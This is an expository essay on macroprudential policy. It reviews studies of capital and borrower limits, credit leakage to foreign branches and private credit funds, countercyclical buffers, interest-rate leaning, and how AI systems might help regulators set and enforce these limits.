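Economists who looked only at average growth tended to find that macroprudential rules lower it. A fair test also counts the bad outcomes the rules are supposed to prevent. Galán (2020), in *The benefits are at the tail*, used quantile regression on 27 EU countries from 1970 to 2018 and found that tightening the rules slightly lowers median growth but raises growth-at-risk by more. In later Bank of Spain calculations with the same kind of model, one tightening during a big financial boom raised growth-at-risk by about 1.7 percentage points after two years, while the boom itself lowered it by about 3 points.

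In Galán's estimates, stricter capital rules take about two years to help, while borrower limits help quickly. In a crisis, loosening capital rules helps at once, but loosening borrower limits does little because banks are already turning risky borrowers away.

Such comparisons are weak because governments choose when to tighten. If they tighten when they see trouble coming, the trouble will look like an effect of the rules. Fernández-Gallardo, Lloyd and Manuel (2026), in *The Transmission of Macroprudential Policy in the Tails*, dealt with this by reading the recorded reasons for about 480 policy actions in 12 European countries between 1990 and 2017. They dropped about a tenth of the actions, which responded to the financial cycle, and kept those with long-term motives, such as putting new international standards into law. Economic conditions over the previous two years did not predict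 the remaining actions.

The table shows the estimated effect of one unit of tightening, roughly one newly introduced measure, in percentage points of growth a year.

| Average yearly growth over the next | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, bad outcome (10th percentile) | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.32 |
| Output, median | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Output, good outcome (90th percentile) | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
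| Credit, very fast growth (90th percentile) | −0.41 | −0.89 | −1.58 | −2.01 |

After four years, output is about 1.3% higher in a bad outcome than it would have been, and about 0.6% lower in a good one. Median output hardly changes. The rules seem to work by preventing credit booms, since they cut the fastest credit growth far more than typical credit growth. This result comes much closer to supporting the counterargument than the Spanish one, where firms simply changed banks.

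The two studies disagree about borrower limits. Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues found that these limits mostly reduced the good outcomes, slightly lowered the median, and did not significantly improve the bad outcomes. Most of the benefit they found came from capital rules. Their estimates for borrower limits are imprecise because such limits are rare in their data.

The newer study's estimates go down only to the 10th percentile, which excludes the part of the tail that matters most for the argument about AI. Economy B has a crisis in about 8% of four-year periods, so the 10th percentile would just miss it, while Galán's 5th percentile would catch it. Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues also had to leave out changes in the countercyclical buffer, because those respond to the cycle by design. Their results therefore apply to permanent rules, and are little help in judging a regulator that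 adjusts the rules as the economy changes.

Simulations fill some of that gap. Minnella, Pereira and Tereanu, in *The devil in the DeTail*, built a model at the ECB in which many firms, households and banks follow set rules and together produce credit booms and busts. The simulated regulator sets the buffer from average inflation-adjusted credit growth over the past four years. The buffer is zero when that growth is below 6.5%, and rises by 0.185 percentage points for each point above it, to a maximum of 2.5%. Credit growth of 12% therefore gives a buffer of about 1%. When unemployment averages more than 5% over three months, the regulator cuts the buffer to zero.

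Compared with a fixed buffer of 2.5%, the releasable one raised credit growth in the worst quarter of slump periods by about 2 percentage points and shortened contractions in credit from four years to three and a half. Building up the buffer had little downside, because lending in good times hardly changed. But this means the buffer mainly helps banks through the slump and does little to slow the borrowing before it. The results also leave out the most dangerous part of a crisis, because a failing bank in the model does no damage to the rest of the economy.

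Like the red-zone warning, this rule could miss a slow build-up during a long calm. If credit grew by 6% a year after inflation and output by 2%, credit would double relative to output in 18 years while the buffer stayed at zero. A real regulator would set different thresholds, and a buffer like Spain's, set at 1% in normal times, would partly make up for a missed build-up.

### Where the lending goes

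Even a strict rule limits only the lenders it covers. British regulators have long set different capital requirements for different banks, and *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) uses those differences to measure the effect of tighter requirements. British banks, and foreign banks' separately incorporated British subsidiaries, lent less when their requirements rose. Branches of foreign banks, which are regulated in their home countries, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction.

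A leak of a third is manageable, and cooperation between countries can shrink it. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, concluded that countries would have to work together to close it. Basel III already requires this for the countercyclical buffer. When one country raises its buffer, other countries must apply it to their own banks' lending there, up to 2.5%.

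Macroprudential policy is harder to apply to lenders that aren't banks. Private credit funds lend directly to companies, often to finance buyouts, with money from investors such as pension funds and life insurers. The International Monetary Fund estimated this market at about $2.1 trillion in 2023, including money investors had promised but the funds had not yet lent. *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation* (Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira) describes the market's growth as a visible result of costly bank rules, and notes that banks still lend to the funds and promise them credit lines. It concludes that systemic risk seems to "migrate, rather than disappear".

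Migration can still make the system safer, because private credit funds usually borrow much less than banks and most of their investors can't withdraw money on demand. But losses grow when a fund's investors are leveraged too. If a fund with a leverage of 2 sees its assets fall by 8%, it loses 16% of its equity. An insurer with a leverage of 10 that has put a fifth of its assets into that fund then loses 3.2% of its assets, which is 32% of its equity. Regulators who check the fund and the insurer separately may find nothing alarming in either.

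Ellis and colleagues also tested whether avoidance makes rules less effective over time. They used a language model to compare pairs of regulatory changes from 21 countries and rank the changes by strictness and complexity. Strict, complex changes lowered a market-based estimate of how much capital banks would lack in a crisis by about 22% over two years. Strict but simple changes also lowered it, but the effect faded within a year, probably because simple rules are easier to get around.

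This is evidence against the cap of 10, which is a very simple rule. But the finding is preliminary, and the language model may have ranked some rules as strict because it had read how well they worked.

### Why the buffers were low in 2020

A buffer can help in a crisis only if it was built up beforehand. When the pandemic struck, countercyclical buffers were only about 0.1% of banks' risk-weighted assets in the euro area, 1% in Britain and zero in the United States. Releasing a 0.1% buffer lets a bank with no losses expand its lending by about 1%, compared with 24% for a full buffer of 2.5%. Banks could also have used their other buffers, but Minnella and colleagues report that many were reluctant to, partly because investors might have taken it as a sign of weakness.

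Britain shows how hard it is to build a buffer in time. In March 2016 the Bank of England announced it would raise the buffer from zero to 0.5% because domestic credit was growing. In July, after the Brexit vote, it cancelled the increase before banks had to meet it.

European regulators learned from 2020 and require banks to hold countercyclical capital buffers. At the start of 2026, the rate was 2.5% in Norway and Denmark, 2% in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, 1% in France, 0.75% in Germany and 0.5% in Spain. The United States has had the power to set a buffer for years but has left it at zero.

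Some other parts of the rulebook are now loosening. Ellis and colleagues report that the United States has moved towards lower capital requirements, including a smaller extra leverage requirement for its largest banks. Britain is adopting the latest Basel rules while leaving overall capital about the same. The EU is raising requirements for many large banks while trying to simplify its rules, and Switzerland has proposed that UBS hold much more capital after its takeover of Credit Suisse.

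Ellis and colleagues cite research showing that politicians often relax bank rules in the next boom to favour growth. If a crisis has a 2% chance of starting each year, a minister who loosens the rules has a 92% chance of getting through a four-year term without one. The extra lending is visible straight away, and so are the buyers turned down under a mortgage cap. In the table above, the benefits of tightening are largest after four years, about when the minister faces the voters or has left office. A longer calm would make the rules harder to defend politically, because each quiet year would make them look less necessary.

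### Should central banks raise interest rates instead?

Interest rates affect every borrower, including those who borrow from private funds. Some economists have therefore argued that central banks should "lean against the wind" by keeping rates higher in a boom than inflation and output alone would justify.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2017), Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, made the best-known case against raising interest rates to curb financial risk. He argued that higher rates are certain to raise unemployment but only slightly reduce the chance of a crisis. They also make any crisis that does come more painful, because the economy is already weak.

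An example with round numbers shows how strong that last point is. Suppose an economy has a 6% chance of being in a crisis at any time, and a crisis adds 5 points to unemployment. Deep slumps do disproportionate harm, so we can measure the loss as the square of the extra unemployment. The expected loss is 0.06 × 25, or 1.5. Suppose the central bank then leans, which adds half a point to unemployment at all times. The loss becomes 0.25 in normal times and 5.5², or 30.25, in a crisis. If leaning lowers the chance of being in a crisis from 6% to 5.8%, the expected loss is about 1.99, up from 1.5. To break even, leaning would have to lower that chance to about 4.2%.

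Svensson found that the costs exceeded the benefits by a wide margin. He added that a credit boom or weak macroprudential policy strengthens his case, because either one makes crises more likely or more severe and so raises the cost of entering a crisis with a weak economy.

Central banks have a further reason not to raise interest rates late in a boom. In *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk*, Schularick, ter Steege and Ward (2021) found that in rich countries since the nineteenth century, unexpected rate rises during credit and asset-price booms were more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one. This could happen because, in Minsky's account, many borrowers by then need new loans to repay old ones.

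But keeping rates low for years is dangerous too. Grimm, Jordà and colleagues (2023), in *Loose Monetary Policy and Financial Instability*, also used long historical data and found that crises become considerably more likely after policy has been loose for a long time. Loose policy seems to raise the risk mainly through fast credit growth and overheated asset prices. The two findings are compatible, because a central bank can do harm by keeping rates too low for years and then do more by raising them abruptly. Crises in Boissay and colleagues' model typically come after this sequence, as did Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

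An AI system that set rates would face the same difficulty. By the time a boom is obvious, raising rates may set off the crisis, so the system would need to avoid long spells of very loose policy or leave the boom to other tools. A cross-country comparison presented by Gelos supports the second option, finding that leaning against loose financial conditions is worthwhile with macroprudential policy but not with monetary policy. Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues argue that some earlier work by Gelos and co-authors is statistically biased because it estimates policy surprises in a separate first step. Using their own method, they still find that macroprudential tightening helps.

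### What could AI change?

No country appears to have put an AI system in charge of these limits, so what follows is inference. The most obvious advantage would be speed, which would matter more for releasing buffers than for building them. A system that recognised a downturn two months earlier could release capital that much sooner. Tightening would still be slow, even with better forecasting. The bold bank, for example, has a leverage of 20, earns 4.5% on its assets and pays 4% on its debt. If it kept all its profit and didn't grow, it would need about seven years to cut its leverage to 10. It could get there sooner by selling new shares or shrinking its lending, but many banks doing that at once could cause the slump the regulator wanted to avoid. This favours a limit that is already in place when the calm begins.

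Finer adjustment may not help much either, because economists don't agree on how strongly a buffer should respond. *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules* (Hecker, Jang and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 models of economies with banks. In its rule, the required capital ratio equals its normal level times (credit-to-output ratio / its normal value)^φ. If the normal requirement is 10% and the credit-to-output ratio is 20% above normal, the requirement is 10% when φ is 0, 12% when φ is 1 and about 17% when φ is 3.

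The best response ranged from none in some of the 12 models to an aggressive one in others. The rule that worked acceptably in all 12 called for only a mild response, and the best rule became more cautious as Hecker and colleagues included more models. Using an AI system to reset the buffer every day would not remove the uncertainty about which model is right. But these models are linear, so they leave out forced sales and probably understate the benefits of buffers.

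AI could do more about coverage. The insurer and the fund in the earlier example look safe one at a time, but a system that could read both sets of accounts would quickly find the stacked leverage. It would need legal access to the data, and lack of that access already stops some authorities from sharing what they know. AI might also make complicated rules cheaper for banks to follow. If Ellis and colleagues are right that strict rules last longer when they are also complicated, regulators could keep the complexity at a lower cost. But banks would also use AI to look for gaps in those rules, so the net effect is hard to predict.

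Removing the political delay may be the most valuable change. A legislature could let an AI system raise the buffer by formula and require ministers to explain in public whenever they overruled it. Even a spreadsheet could apply the ECB economists' formula, but governments have mostly preferred to keep their discretion. An AI system with a long record of good forecasts might be harder to overrule, but its record on forecasting crises would be the shortest. After twenty quiet years, a system that still set high buffers would look overcautious, and its designers would face pressure to loosen its settings.

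### Would people trust the limits too much?

Strict, well-enforced limits could themselves create a false sense of safety. Trusting a limit does little harm where it holds, because a bank at its cap can't respond to the calm by borrowing more. The danger comes when banks can take on leverage that the limit doesn't cover. Suppose creditors stop checking because they trust the regulator to enforce a leverage cap of 10, while a bank uses derivatives to raise its true leverage to 15 without the regulator noticing. An 8% fall in the value of its assets would then cost it 120% of its equity.

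European capital rules gave the bonds of euro-area governments, including Greece, a risk weight of zero, so banks could hold them without setting aside any capital against default. In 2012 Greece cut the face value of its bonds held by private investors by more than half. The rule had given banks no reason to hold fewer Greek bonds, though it had not caused Greece's debts.

Regulators can try to keep investors alert to a bank's risks by exposing them to losses if it fails. Since 2008 they have required the largest banks to issue debt that does this. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities wiped out about $17 billion of such debt at Credit Suisse. The bank's troubles had been public for years, and its bondholders had demanded higher interest, but that was not enough to save it.
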